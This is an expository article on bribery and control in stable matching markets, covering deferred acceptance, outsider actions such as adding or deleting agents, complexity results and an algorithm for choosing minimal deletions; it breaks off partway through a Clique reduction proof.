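# Bribery and control in stable matching

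## Stable matching and what an outsider can change

Stable matching is the problem of pairing the members of two groups, such as students and supervisors or doctors and hospitals, when everybody ranks the possible partners on the other side. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Economists and computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1960s, and school systems and medical job markets use procedures based on it. An outsider can interfere through bribery, which means getting people to change their rankings, or through control, which means changing who takes part or which pairings the rules allow. Researchers study how few such changes will produce the result an outsider wants, and whether there is a practical way to find them.

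*Bribery and Control in Stable Marriage* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2020) began the systematic study of such interference and introduces it with an invented story. Professor X wants to assign students to final-year projects. Each member of her research group proposes a project, interested students rank the projects, the group members rank the students, and a stable matching determines who works with whom. (Glasgow and York are among the universities that have used a central scheme for this.) Everybody in the group can see the lists. Two days before the deadline, one member works out that the only stable matching does not give him the student he has already started planning with, so he persuades two undecided students to register this year. As a result, another member now gets her last choice in some of the stable matchings. She tells two colleagues how well two of the registered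 students did in her tutorial, and they move those students up their lists. On the last day, Professor X notices that several stable matchings exist. She expects arguments about which one to use, so she tells the two newest group members, who hardly know the students, how to change their rankings.

All three schemers work through other people rather than changing their own lists. The first wants one particular pair to be possible, the second wants to avoid a bad partner, and Professor X wants there to be only one stable matching.

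### Stable matchings and deferred acceptance

The model has two groups of *agents*, conventionally called men (m1, m2, ...) and women (w1, w2, ...), whatever they stand for in practice. Each group has n agents, and each agent ranks everyone in the other group without ties. The agents and their preference lists make up the *instance*.

A *matching* is a set of man–woman pairs in which nobody appears twice, and it is *complete* if it includes everyone. A man and a woman who are not matched to each other form a *blocking pair* if each of them is either single or prefers the other to his or her partner. A matching without a blocking pair is *stable*. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (1962) illustrated instability with a student who prefers another college, which in turn prefers that student to one it has admitted. The student asks to transfer, the college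 agrees and drops the other student, and the original assignment no longer holds.

A small market from Boehmer and colleagues will serve as the running example.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1 | w3 | w2 |
| m2 | w3 | w1 | w2 |
| m3 | w1 | w2 | w3 |
| w1 | m1 | m2 | m3 |
| w2 | m2 | m1 | m3 |
| w3 | m3 | m2 | m1 |

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching exists for any set of preference lists. Their proof gives a procedure that finds one, now known as *deferred acceptance*. In the first round, every man proposes to the woman at the top of his list. Each woman holds the best proposal she receives, without accepting it yet, and rejects the rest. In each later round, the men who were just rejected propose to the next woman on their lists, and each woman again holds only the best proposal she has received so far. When a round passes without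 a rejection, the women accept the proposals they are holding.

In the example, m1 and m3 first propose to w1, and m2 proposes to w3. The woman w1 holds m1 and turns down m3. In the second round, m3 proposes to w2, who has no other offer and holds him. The procedure stops with the matching {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2}.

The outcome must be stable. Suppose a man prefers some woman to the one he ends up with. He works down his list in order, so he proposed to her earlier, and she refused him for somebody she preferred. Women in this procedure only switch to men they like better, so she also prefers her final partner to him and has no wish to leave with him.

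If the women propose instead, each approaches a different man, nobody refuses, and the result is {m1w1, m2w2, m3w3}, which is also stable. There are no other stable matchings, because m1 and w1 rank each other first and would block any matching that separated them, and there are only two ways to pair the other four. Between the two stable matchings, m2 and m3 trade partners, which is the simplest case of an exchange called a rotation.

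The two results are also the two extremes of what stability allows. In {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2}, m2 has his first choice and m3 his second, while in the other matching each has his last. The women w2 and w3 have the opposite preference between the two matchings. Gale and Shapley showed that every member of the proposing side always likes the resulting matching at least as well as any other stable matching. To prove this, they consider the first time a man m is refused by a woman w who is his partner in some stable matching. She refuses him for another man, m′, who has so far been refused only by women he could not have in any stable matching. So m′ prefers w to any other woman he could have in a stable matching. But then m′ and w would leave their partners for each other in the matching that pairs m with w, which contradicts its stability. Hence no man is ever refused by a woman he could have in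 a stable matching.

When the two sides are equal in number and everyone's list is complete, every stable matching gives everyone a partner. Once an outsider removes somebody or forbids a pair, some agents may stay single. McVitie and Wilson (1970), in *Stable marriage assignment for unequal sets*, proved that a person who is single in one stable matching is single in all of them. This result is usually called the Rural Hospitals Theorem, after the unpopular country hospitals that could not fill their posts for junior doctors and would not have filled any more under a different stable matching.

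*Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) compares the men's best stable matching with the women's best to show that the same people are matched in every stable matching. The women's best is the worst stable matching for every man, so any man who has a partner in it has one in every other stable matching, including the men's best. The men's best therefore has at least as many pairs as the women's best. The same argument with the sides exchanged gives the opposite inequality, so the two have equally many pairs and must involve the same people. Each agent ranks every other stable matching between these two, so those matchings involve the same people too.

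If we add a fourth man to the example and all three women rank him last, both stable matchings remain stable, and he is single in both. Choosing a different stable matching therefore can't help him, so he can get a partner only if someone changes the instance.

### Five kinds of change

Boehmer and colleagues allow an outsider five kinds of action. In each version of the problem, the outsider uses only one kind, at most ℓ times, where ℓ is the *budget*.

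A *Swap* exchanges two neighbouring entries in one agent's list. Moving somebody up four places takes four swaps, and completely reversing a list of n names takes n(n−1)/2, so the number of swaps grows with the distance from the agent's true preferences. Even one swap can change which matchings are stable. If m1 and m2 are exchanged at the top of w1's list, so that it reads m2, m1, m3, the women's best matching from before is no longer stable, because m2 and w1 now block it. The matching {m1w2, m2w1, m3w3} becomes stable, and in it m1 drops from his first choice to his last, although his own list is unchanged.

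A *Reorder* rearranges an agent's whole preference list and counts as one action. It models a briber who buys the agent outright, whereas Swap models one who has to persuade agents gradually.

Either action can mean that the agent's real preferences change, as they might after good advertising, or that the agent only hands in a false list. A false list is enough if a central office computes the matching and nobody can reverse it, but the result is then stable only with respect to the submitted lists. If w1 had only pretended to prefer m2 in the example above, she and m1 would still prefer each other to their assigned partners.

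*Forbidding a pair*, which the papers call DeleteAcceptability, makes one man and one woman unacceptable to each other. Each is removed from the other's list, so they cannot be matched or form a blocking pair. An organiser can do this by changing the eligibility rules, and a briber can do it by persuading someone to rule out a candidate, so the action falls between control and bribery.

*Delete* removes an agent from the market and from everyone's list. If m1 is deleted from the example market, w1 is free to match with m3, who ranks her first. The only stable matching is then {m2w3, m3w1}, and w2 stays single. *Add* brings in an agent from a given reserve of men and women who are not yet in the market. All the lists already rank the people in the reserve, so an added agent takes their existing place on each list. The outsider may add or delete different numbers of men and women.

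An outsider can use different actions to bring about the same pairing. In their survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025), Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a dance class of two women and two men. Anna and Belle both prefer Chris to David, Chris prefers Anna, and David prefers Belle. The only stable matching pairs Anna with Chris and Belle with David. A teacher who wants Belle to dance with Chris can declare Chris too short for Anna, injure Anna so that she drops out, or invite a newcomer whom Anna likes better than Chris. Any one of these actions puts Belle and Chris together in a stable matching.

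Some of the actions can also imitate others. Boehmer and colleagues show, for instance, how Add can imitate Delete. Each agent *a* is given a "binding agent" on the other side, which starts outside the market, and the two rank each other first. Adding the binding agent ties up *a* for good, which has the same effect on everybody else as deleting *a*. Swap can imitate all the other actions if the preference lists are padded with dummy agents. With ℓ+1 dummies between two agents on a list, the budget cannot cover exchanging those two, so the designer of the instance can choose exactly which swaps are possible. The dummies rank one another first, so they do not interfere with the other agents' matches. In this sense Swap is the most powerful of the five actions, but not every problem is necessarily hardest for Swap, because the translations do not carry over to every goal.

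### Three goals

The least demanding goal, *Constructive-Exists*, is for a chosen pair, written m\*w\*, to be in at least one stable matching after the changes. The single swap in w1's list achieved this for m2 and w1, but it did not guarantee that they would end up together. The men's best matching {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2} is still stable after the swap, and a scheme in which the men propose will still produce it. The first schemer in Professor X's group took the same risk when he settled for being with his student in some stable matching.

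Under the definition of this goal, the outsider may not use Reorder on the lists of m\* and w\*. Otherwise, two actions would always be enough, because the outsider could put each at the top of the other's list.

*Exact-Exists* is the problem of finding changes that make a given complete matching M\* stable. *Exact-Unique* is the problem of finding changes that make M\* the only stable matching, which was Professor X's goal. For the women's best matching in the example, Exact-Exists requires no actions because the matching is already stable, while Exact-Unique requires at least one because there is another stable matching.

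These two definitions don't work for Add and Delete. Suppose M\* is {m1w2, m2w3, m3w1} and the outsider deletes m1. M\* is then no longer possible, because w2's intended partner is gone. With Add, M\* may likewise include agents who are still in the reserve. Boehmer and colleagues therefore let M\* cover all agents, including those in the reserve, and require only that some part of M\* be stable (or the only stable matching) among the agents present at the end. The outsider accepts only pairs in M\*, but allows some agents to stay single.

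In the example, deleting m1 alone is enough, since {m2w3, m3w1} is part of M\* and is stable once m1 has left. The requirement still rules out some deletions. If the outsider deleted both m1 and w3, w2 and m2 would lose their intended partners and, since they accept each other, would form a blocking pair.

Whether the lists are strict affects how hard Constructive-Exists is. With a budget of zero, it is the old question of whether a given pair is in any stable matching, which a fast algorithm can answer if there are no ties. If agents may rank several people equally, and a pair blocks only if both partners strictly improve, this question is computationally hard even without bribery.

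### What counts as easy and hard

Five actions and three goals make fifteen problems. Each is a yes-or-no question: can the outsider reach the goal with at most ℓ actions?

A problem can be solved in *polynomial time* if some method solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Deferred acceptance finds a stable matching in polynomial time because no man proposes to the same woman twice. With n people on each side, there are at most n² proposals, so a market of a thousand men and a thousand women needs at most a million.

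The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, even if finding one might take very long. All fifteen problems are in NP, because one can carry out a given list of changes and see whether they worked. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. To prove that a problem is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into it. For example, they might start from Clique (deciding whether a network contains k points that are all directly linked to one another) and turn each network into a matching market so that the outsider can succeed exactly when the network contains k such points. A fast method for the matching problem would then also solve Clique quickly.

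An outsider with a small budget might hope to escape this. The obvious approach is to try every possible set of ℓ changes. In a market with a thousand agents on each side there are about 265 trillion ways to delete five of them. For a fixed ℓ that number is still bounded by a power of the market's size, but the power grows with ℓ. Problems of this kind form the class called XP, and Boehmer and colleagues found that all fifteen of theirs are in it. (For Reorder this takes real work, because one action already has n! possible results.)

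A method is much better if it needs f(ℓ) steps times a fixed power of the input size, where f may be any computable function, even a fast-growing one. A problem that can be solved by such a method is called *fixed-parameter tractable*. If the number of steps were 2^ℓ times the square of the number of agents, five deletions among two thousand agents would take 128 million steps, which a modern computer can do quickly.

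Researchers believe that no such method exists for problems that are *W[1]-hard* or *W[2]-hard*. Clique, measured by k, is the standard W[1]-hard problem. A typical W[2]-hard problem is Hitting Set, where the task is to decide whether some k elements include at least one from every set in a given collection. W[2] contains W[1], so W[2]-hardness is at least as strong a claim as W[1]-hardness. The proofs are again translations, but now the budget in the new market must also depend only on k and not on the size of the network.

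These conclusions rest on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. W[1]-hardness rules out fixed-parameter tractability only if some problems in W[1] are not fixed-parameter tractable, which is a stronger assumption. Very few specialists doubt either assumption.

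Two features of the model also affect how much a hardness result should reassure an organiser. First, hardness concerns the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues call such results a shield against manipulation, but a breakable one, since it protects only against somebody who wants the cheapest attack in every possible market. Someone who targets one particular market and can spend more than the minimum may still succeed. Second, the outsider knows every list, an assumption that Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) defend for elections in *Anyone but Him*. Complete knowledge is a special case of any more general model that lets one specify how much the attacker knows, so hardness proved for it carries over to the general model. The fast methods may not carry over, because an attacker who has to guess the lists may be unable to use them.

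### From rigged elections to rigged matchings

The model came from the study of voting. In *How hard is it to control an election?* (1992), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked what an election's chair could achieve without changing anyone's opinion. The chair knows all the votes and wants a certain candidate to be the only winner. Hemaspaandra and colleagues list the seven methods in the 1992 paper: adding candidates, removing them, splitting them into groups in two different ways, and adding, removing or splitting up the voters.

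Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick sorted voting rules into three classes for each means of control. A rule is immune if the chair can never succeed that way, vulnerable if the chair can succeed and a fast method finds how, and resistant if the chair can succeed but finding how is NP-hard. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, it is easy to work out which voters to add or remove but hard to work out which candidates to add or remove. Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every rival head to head, is resistant to control through the voters. It is immune to control by adding candidates, because a candidate who already loses to someone can't become the winner when more candidates join.

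The Add and Delete actions correspond to an election chair's powers to add and remove voters or candidates. But in a matching market, every agent is both a voter and a candidate. Deleting an agent removes its preference list and also its entry in every list on the other side, so the effects are harder to foresee than in an election.

Bribery came into the study of elections later, with *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2009), which asks whether an outsider can make a chosen candidate win by changing the preference lists of at most k voters. This is the Reorder action with a budget of k. The paper also considers voters with individual prices, whereas Boehmer and colleagues charge the same for every action. Swap has a precedent in a voting rule that Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) devised in the nineteenth century, under which the winner is the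 candidate who needs the fewest exchanges of neighbouring names on the ballots to beat every rival.

Faliszewski and colleagues stress that they use "bribe" to mean simply a payment, with no moral failing implied on either side. Chen and colleagues go further. They compare bribery in elections to campaign management and consider control, which is what people usually mean by a rigged election, much more objectionable. In a matching market, which is worse depends on the case. Professor X has every right to decide who may register for her scheme, and a colleague who exaggerates a student's merits is arguably doing something worse.

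### Agents who lie for their own benefit

Much older work covers a different kind of interference, in which the agents themselves submit false preference lists to get better partners. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty the best policy for everyone. A procedure can do so for one side, since no man gains by lying when the men propose.

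When the men propose, the women may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example market, w3 ends up with m2, her second choice. Suppose she instead claims that only m3 is acceptable to her. She then rejects m2, who proposes to w1, is rejected, and proposes to w2. Since w2 prefers m2 to m3, whose proposal she has been holding, she rejects m3, who then proposes to w3. By shortening her list, w3 gets her first choice. Roth explains in his later survey that any agent whose partner is not the best he or she could have in a stable matching can gain in the same way, provided the others tell the truth.

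Agents lie about their preferences only if they gain from it, which limits what lying can achieve. A 1987 theorem of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, included in Roth's survey, states that if a group of agents misstate their preferences, no matching that is stable for the false lists can be better for all of them than every matching that is stable for the true ones. Bribery is not limited in this way, because the people who take the bribe need not like the result. In both original stable matchings, w1 is matched with m1, her favourite. After the single swap in her list, she may end up with m2. She has no reason to make this swap on her own, but someone who wants m2 and w1 matched has an obvious reason to pay her for it.

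The outsider may also mean well. In *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems* (2022), Bérczi, Csáji and Király consider a central authority that already has a preferred outcome and wants the agents to accept it, if necessary by compensating them. Such an authority can also use the smallest sufficient change to choose between outcomes, since Boehmer and colleagues suggest treating it as a matching's distance from stability. If Professor X likes none of the stable matchings, she can choose, from the matchings she does like, the one that needs the fewest swaps to become stable.

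The two subjects overlap in places. In 2014, Yannai Gonczarowski studied how all the agents on one side can together falsify their lists so that a given matching becomes the only stable one, which is also the goal in Exact-Unique. But his agents may change their own lists as much as they like and may also declare people unacceptable, while the briber in Boehmer and colleagues' work can bribe anyone on either side and must limit the number of changes.

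## Removing agents so that a chosen pair can be matched

Constructive-Exists, the goal of getting a chosen pair m\*w\* into at least one stable matching, is NP-hard for all five actions except Delete. For Delete, Boehmer and colleagues give a method that finds the smallest number of agents to remove and takes little more work than computing a single stable matching.

The method starts from the people who could prevent m\* and w\* from being stably matched. A woman is a *rival* if m\* prefers her to w\*, and a man is a rival if w\* prefers him to m\*. When m\* is matched to w\*, a rival woman who prefers m\* to her own partner forms a blocking pair with him. So in any stable matching that contains m\*w\*, every rival woman still in the market must have a partner she prefers to m\*, and every rival man must have a partner he prefers to w\*.

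In the dance class described by Chen and colleagues, the target pair is Belle and Chris, and Anna is their only rival. Anna would leave any other partner for Chris, her first choice, so a teacher who can only remove people has to remove her. In a larger market, some rivals can stay because partners they prefer are available. But several rivals may need the same partner, and the outsider has to find out how many will be left without one.

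### The algorithm

1. List the rivals: the women m\* prefers to w\*, and the men w\* prefers to m\*.
2. Strike out every pairing that would leave a rival wanting to break up the target pair. A rival man loses w\* and every woman he ranks below her. A rival woman loses m\* and every man she ranks below him. Then set m\* and w\* aside, since they are meant for each other.
3. Find a stable matching among the remaining agents, using only the remaining pairings. Deferred acceptance does this if each man proposes only to women who are still on his list.
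4. Delete the rivals who have no partner in that matching. If there are more than ℓ of them, the goal is out of reach.

Step 3 can produce any stable matching. By the Rural Hospitals Theorem, the same agents are single in every stable matching, so the algorithm always returns the same set.

Suppose the outsider wants to match m3 and w1 in the example market. Since m3 ranks w1 first, there are no rival women. But w1 prefers both m1 and m2 to m3, so both men are rivals. m1's first choice is w1, so step 2 leaves him with nobody. m2's first choice is w3, so he keeps her and loses w1 and w2. Once m3 and w1 are set aside, m2w3 is the only pairing left, and m1 is the only rival without a partner. Deleting him is enough to make {m2w3, m3w1} stable. w2 is also single, but she is not a rival and can stay in the market, since both remaining men prefer their partners to her.

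Matching m1 with w2 takes more deletions. The rivals are w1 and w3, whom m1 prefers to w2, and m2, whom w2 prefers to m1. Since w1 ranks m1 first, she loses every pairing. Since w3 ranks m1 last, she can still be paired with m2 or m3, while m2 loses only w2. Both m2 and m3 then compete for w3, who prefers m3, so the rivals w1 and m2 are left without partners. If the outsider deletes both, {m1w2, m3w3} is stable.

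### Why the target pair is then stable

After adding m\*w\* to the matching from step 3 and deleting the single rivals, neither m\* nor w\* can be part of a blocking pair, because every remaining rival has a partner whom he or she prefers to them.

No two other agents, m and w, can form a blocking pair. If step 2 left their pairing in place, this follows because the matching from step 3 is stable. If step 2 struck it out, then at least one of them is a rival, say m, who ranks w no higher than w\*. But m has a partner he prefers to w\*, so he also prefers that partner to w. The same argument works if w is the rival.

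### Why fewer deletions are never enough

The proof that no smaller set is enough uses the lemma that when one agent leaves a market, at most one previously single agent can gain a partner. The lemma holds even if some preference lists are incomplete, as they are after step 2.

To prove it, let *a* be the agent who leaves, and compare a stable matching from before the departure (the old one) with one from after it (the new one). Draw every agent as a point, and join two points by a line if those agents are partners in exactly one of the two matchings. Each agent has at most one old partner and one new partner, so the lines form separate loops and paths, with old and new pairs alternating along them. Everyone on a loop has a partner in both matchings. An agent who is single in exactly one matching has only one line, so is at the end of a path.

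Suppose a path a1, a2, a3, ... does not include *a* and starts with an old pair, a1a2. In the new matching, a1 is single and would rather be matched with a2. Since the new matching is stable, a2 must have a new partner, a3, whom it prefers to a1. The old matching, in which a2 was paired with a1, is also stable, so a3 must have had an old partner, a4, whom it prefers to a2. By the same argument, each agent on the path needs another partner further along. But the market is finite, so the path must end, and its last pair would block one of the two matchings. A path that starts with a new pair leads to the same contradiction.

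Every path must therefore include *a*, so there is at most one path. Since *a* has no partner in the new matching, *a* is at one end of the path. Only the agent at the other end can have gone from single to matched.

For example, in the search for a way to match m1 and w2, w3 was with m3 after step 2, while m2 and w1 were single. If m3 leaves, w3 takes m2 instead. The path runs from m3 through w3 to m2, who gains a partner, and w1 is still single.

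Now suppose that deleting some set of k agents puts m\*w\* in a stable matching. We make these deletions one at a time in the reduced market from step 3, and after each one we count the rivals who are still present and single. At the start, this count equals the number of agents the algorithm would delete. At the end it must be zero, because every remaining rival needs a partner they prefer to the target, and step 2 left all such pairings in place.

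Deleting one agent lowers the count by at most one. If the deleted agent had a partner, then by the lemma at most one unmatched rival gains a partner. If the agent was unmatched, nobody else gains a partner, because the old matching remains stable without that agent. The count then falls by one if the agent was a rival and otherwise stays the same. So k must be at least the number of agents the algorithm deletes.

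Boehmer and colleagues think Delete is easy when the other actions are not because removing a single rival always solves one problem and never two. With Add, there may be several ways to deal with a rival, or none. With Reorder, one action can provide partners for an unmatched man and an unmatched woman at once, so a similar method only guarantees a solution at most twice as large as necessary.

The running time is O(n²), meaning the number of steps grows no faster than the square of the number of agents on each side. The two sides' preference lists have 2n² entries in total, so this is proportional to the time needed to read the input. The outsider never has to try different sets of deletions, and uses the budget ℓ only in the final comparison.

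### Several pairs, or just one agent

The same algorithm works if the outsider wants several pairs together in one stable matching. Step 1 then lists the rivals of all the chosen pairs, and step 2 strikes out any pairing that would leave a rival wanting to break up one of those pairs. No man and woman from different chosen pairs may prefer each other to their partners, because the outsider cannot delete either of them. For instance, no deletions can produce a stable matching with both m1w2 and m2w1, since m1 and w1 are each other's first choice.

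Sometimes the outsider only wants a particular agent to have a partner, and any partner will do. Chen and Schlotter (2025), in *Control in Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates*, solve this by running the algorithm once for each possible partner and choosing the answer that removes the fewest agents. With at most n possible partners, this takes O(n³) steps. They also extend the method to Stable Roommates, the one-sided version of the problem.

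The fourth man from the previous section, whom all three women rank last, is single in every stable matching, so matching him requires at least one deletion. Removing any one of the other three men is enough, because the remaining three men and three women all have complete lists and everyone finds a partner. Deletion is also the computationally easy action for this goal. Chen and Schlotter's overview lists the problem as NP-complete when the action is either adding agents or forbidding pairs.

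### Unequal prices

The proof counts deletions, so it depends on every deletion being equally difficult. In practice, an organiser may find it much harder to exclude a senior colleague than to turn away a late applicant.

To match m1 with w2, the algorithm deleted w1 and m2. Deleting w1 and m3 also works, because w3 is then free for m2, who prefers her to w2 and so no longer forms a blocking pair with w2. Both solutions take two deletions, but if removing m2 costs five units and removing m3 costs one, the second is four units cheaper. The algorithm misses it because it deletes only rivals, and m3 is not a rival.

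In a market this small, one can compare the alternatives by hand. For the general case, Gupta and Jain (2025), in *Manipulation With(out) Money in Matching Market*, let each action have its own price and find that all the problems they consider become W[1]-hard, including that of getting one chosen agent matched. They remain W[1]-hard when difficulty is measured by the budget together with the number of agents who are single before the outsider acts. Even an outsider with a small budget therefore probably has no fast method that works in every market.

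Protected agents, whom the outsider may not remove, are a special case of unequal prices, because they can be modelled as agents whose price exceeds the budget. *Manipulating the outcome of stable matching and roommates problems* contains a similar result for Stable Roommates, where removing agents to create a stable matching becomes NP-hard if some agents are protected.

### When the pair has to be in every stable matching

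To guarantee that the target pair is matched, an outsider needs the pair to be in every stable matching. Boehmer and colleagues note that their algorithm does not work for this stronger goal.

After the outsider deletes w1 and m2, the target matching {m1w2, m3w3} is stable, but so is {m1w3, m3w2}. Both men prefer the second matching, so if the men propose, they get that matching and m1 is not matched with w2. If the outsider deletes w1 and m3 instead, m2 and w3 are each other's first choice among the remaining agents, so {m1w2, m2w3} is the only stable matching. Both solutions delete two agents, but the algorithm for choosing deletions returns the first, which does not guarantee that m1 and w2 are matched.

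The algorithm can also delete the wrong number of agents. If the target is m2w2, it deletes nobody, because this pair is already in the women's best stable matching. But the men's best stable matching pairs m2 with w3. To guarantee m2w2, the outsider has to remove at least one agent, and removing w3 is enough.

### How many agents have to go

The algorithm quickly finds the minimum number of agents to delete, but that number may be large. Boehmer and colleagues tested it on artificial markets of 30 to 200 agents, where every preference list was equally likely and the target pair was chosen at random. Deleting around 10% of the agents was usually enough. This surprised them, and they concluded that Delete seems to be quite powerful.

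The figure is low given the number of rivals. In a random market, a man is on average about halfway down a woman's list, and vice versa, so about half of all agents are rivals of a random target pair. Most of these rivals evidently find a partner they like better.

That is easier when tastes differ as much as they do in random lists. At the opposite extreme is a market of 100 men and 100 women in which all the men rank the women in the same order and all the women rank the men in the same order. To match the 10th-ranked man with the 60th-ranked woman, an outsider has to delete 50 women, because the man prefers 59 women to her and only nine of them will be matched with the men ranked above him. For a random target pair, the average is about 33 deletions, or a sixth of all the agents. Real preferences probably lie between these extremes, since applicants tend to agree about which places are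 the most desirable but not about everything.

Boehmer and colleagues describe their experiments as very preliminary, and they did not use data from a real market. Randomly chosen target pairs may also differ from the pairs an outsider would want to match. Someone trying to help a pair that already almost fits may need only one or two deletions. On the other hand, deleting 10% of a market with 200 agents means excluding 20 people, which an organiser would struggle to do without raising questions.

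## Adding agents so that a chosen pair can be matched

The first schemer in Professor X's group got the student he wanted by recruiting two others. Extra students give his colleagues more choice, so a colleague who would have taken his student may now prefer a newcomer. Adding people can therefore get a chosen pair matched, as removing people can, but working out whom to add is much harder than working out whom to remove.

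### What a newcomer does

Without m1, the example market has only one stable matching, {m2w3, m3w1}, and w2 is single. Suppose m1 joins and proposes to w1, his first choice. She prefers him to m3, so she drops m3, who proposes to his second choice, w2. She is single and accepts. The result is {m1w1, m2w3, m3w2}, so an outsider who wants to match m3 with w2 needs only this one addition. The change leaves w1 and w2 better off and m3 worse off, while m2 and w3 stay matched. Adding m1 also rules out the pair m3w1, since m1 and w1 are each other's first choice.

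The procedure still ends in the men's best stable matching even though m1 proposed late, because the proof that no woman ever refuses a man she could be matched with in a stable matching works for any order of proposals.

Any man who enters can set off a chain like this. He may displace another man, who moves on and may displace a third. Every woman in the chain switches to somebody she likes better, and each displaced man moves down his list. The chain ends when a single woman accepts a proposal or a man has nobody left to ask. So a newcomer either gives one single woman a partner or leaves one man single, possibly himself.

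If the women propose, adding m1 makes a bigger difference. Before he joins, w1 and w2 both propose first to m2, and the men refuse four proposals before the procedure stops at {m2w3, m3w1}. After he joins, each woman proposes to a different man and is accepted, so all three women get their first choice, while m2 and m3 both drop from their first choice to their last.

Crawford (1991), in *Comparative Statics in Matching Markets*, proved in general that agents who enter on one side never hurt anyone on the other side and never help anyone on their own side. For the case where the women propose and new men enter, he showed step by step that a man who was already there refuses a woman in the larger market only if he also refuses her in the smaller one. These men therefore refuse no additional women and receive no additional proposals.

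The theorem compares the men's best matchings before and after the entry, or the women's best matchings before and after it. It does not cover a switch from one to the other. In the example, adding a fourth man whom all the women rank last does not change the other agents' stable matchings. But if the organiser switched from the women's best matching to the men's best when he joined, w3 would go from m3, her first choice, to m2.

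Crawford credits the first results of this kind to Kelso and Crawford (1982), *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*. They studied a labour market in which firms can hire several workers and salaries can vary, and assumed that workers are "gross substitutes", which means roughly that a firm doesn't lose interest in one worker because another has become too expensive. Under this assumption, adding firms never hurts the workers and adding workers never hurts the firms in the stable outcome that is best for the firms. Crawford's later paper added the effect on the newcomers' own side and the corresponding results for the stable outcome that is best for the workers.

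For one-to-one markets, *Respect for Improvements and Comparative Statics in Matching Markets* (Kominers, 2024) also credits a 1985 paper by David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor. They treated a new woman as someone who was always in the market but found every man unacceptable. Her entry is then a change in her preferences, and the result follows from known facts about how a market's stable matchings are related. Kominers also treats entry as a change in preferences, but then uses the theorem that, when the men propose, no man does worse because women have moved him up their lists. A woman who stops rejecting everyone has moved every man up relative to staying single, so her entry leaves no man worse off.

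Kominers also gives an example in which adding one woman makes every man better off and every woman already present worse off. At first, Alex is matched with Yvette, Bob is matched with Xena, and Charlie is single. Then Zelda, whom all three men rank first, enters and is matched with Alex. Yvette is now matched with Bob, and Xena with Charlie.

### Why one addition can undo another

As with deletion, an outsider who wants to match m\* with w\* must ensure that every rival has a partner good enough to keep him or her from breaking up the pair. By the theorem, adding men makes it easier to satisfy the rival women, but it also pushes the men who are already there down their lists, and a rival man who falls far enough will want w\*. Adding women has the opposite effects.

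The outsider therefore can't simply add everyone available, and whether one newcomer helps may depend on who else joins. Boehmer and colleagues use this to prove that the problem is hard. They translate Clique, the search for k mutually linked points in a network, into a market where the outsider must choose which newcomers to add.

### Turning a network into a market

The translation starts with the target pair and k(k−1)/2 *penalising women*, one for each link that a clique of k points would contain. All are rivals, since m\* prefers them to w\*. Each would accept m\* unless she can get an *edge man*. There is one edge man for each link in the network. To match m\* with w\*, the outsider has to free enough edge men for all the penalising women.

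Each edge man belongs to a *gadget*, a small group of agents whose preference lists make them behave in a planned way. An edge gadget also contains an edge woman and a reserve man who is not yet in the market. Each point of the network has a vertex gadget, made up of a vertex man, a vertex woman and another reserve man. Finally, k women, called spare women here, can take in displaced vertex men.

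| Agent | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| m\* | the penalising women, then w\* |
| w\* | the vertex men, then m\* |
| Penalising woman | the edge men, then m\* |
| Edge man | his edge woman, the vertex women at the two ends of his link, the penalising women |
| Edge woman | her reserve man, her edge man |
| Vertex man | his vertex woman, the spare women, w\* |
| Vertex woman | her reserve man, the edge men of the links at her point, her vertex man |
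| Spare woman | the vertex men |
| Reserve man | the edge woman or vertex woman in his gadget |

Everybody ranks the remaining agents below these, in any order. Agents of the same type rank the members of any group in the same order, except that the links at a point differ from one vertex woman to the next. Boehmer and colleagues also include filler women, whom every man ranks below all other women, to make the two sides equal in size. The filler women do not affect whether the target pair can be matched.

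At the start, every edge man is matched with his edge woman and every vertex man with his vertex woman. No edge man is available to the penalising women, so any of them who is single would form a blocking pair with m\*.

When the outsider adds the reserve man of an edge, the edge man loses his edge woman and proposes in turn to the vertex women at the edge's two endpoints. Each of them prefers him to her vertex man, so she rejects him only if she already has someone better. The outsider can arrange this by adding the reserve man of her vertex, whom she ranks first. This takes one addition per vertex and also displaces the vertex man. He then needs one of the k spare women, since otherwise he would propose to w\*, who prefers him to m\*.

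### Finding three linked points

For example, suppose a network has four points, A, B, C and D, and the links AB, AC, BC and CD. With k = 3, the problem is to decide whether three of the points are all linked to one another. The market has three penalising women and three spare women, and the reserve contains eight men, one for each point and one for each link. The budget is six, enough to add the men for three points and three links.

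A, B and C form a clique. The outsider adds the reserve men for these three vertices and for the edges AB, AC and BC, and each of these men is matched with the woman he ranks first. The three displaced vertex men go to the three spare women. The three displaced edge men propose to the vertex women of A, B and C, who reject them because each now has her first choice. The edge men then propose to the penalising women, who accept them.

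Now m\* cannot get any of the penalising women. The woman w\* cannot get any of the vertex men either, because three of them have spare women they prefer to her and the vertex man of D still has his first choice. So m\* and w\* can be matched in a stable matching.

Suppose the outsider chooses AB, BC and CD instead. These three links touch all four points, so freeing their edge men for the penalising women takes seven additions. Even if the budget allowed seven, there would be four displaced vertex men and only three spare women. The fourth man would turn to w\*, and she would leave m\* for him. Leaving out D's reserve man would not help, because the edge man of CD would then take D's vertex woman, so one penalising woman would have no partner and D's vertex man would still be displaced.

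### Why only a clique works

The same argument applies to every network. Suppose m\* and w\* are matched to each other in a stable matching after some agents are added. Then every penalising woman must be matched to an edge man, because she ranks everyone else below m\*. The edge woman of each of these men must be matched to her reserve man, since otherwise she and the edge man would form a blocking pair.

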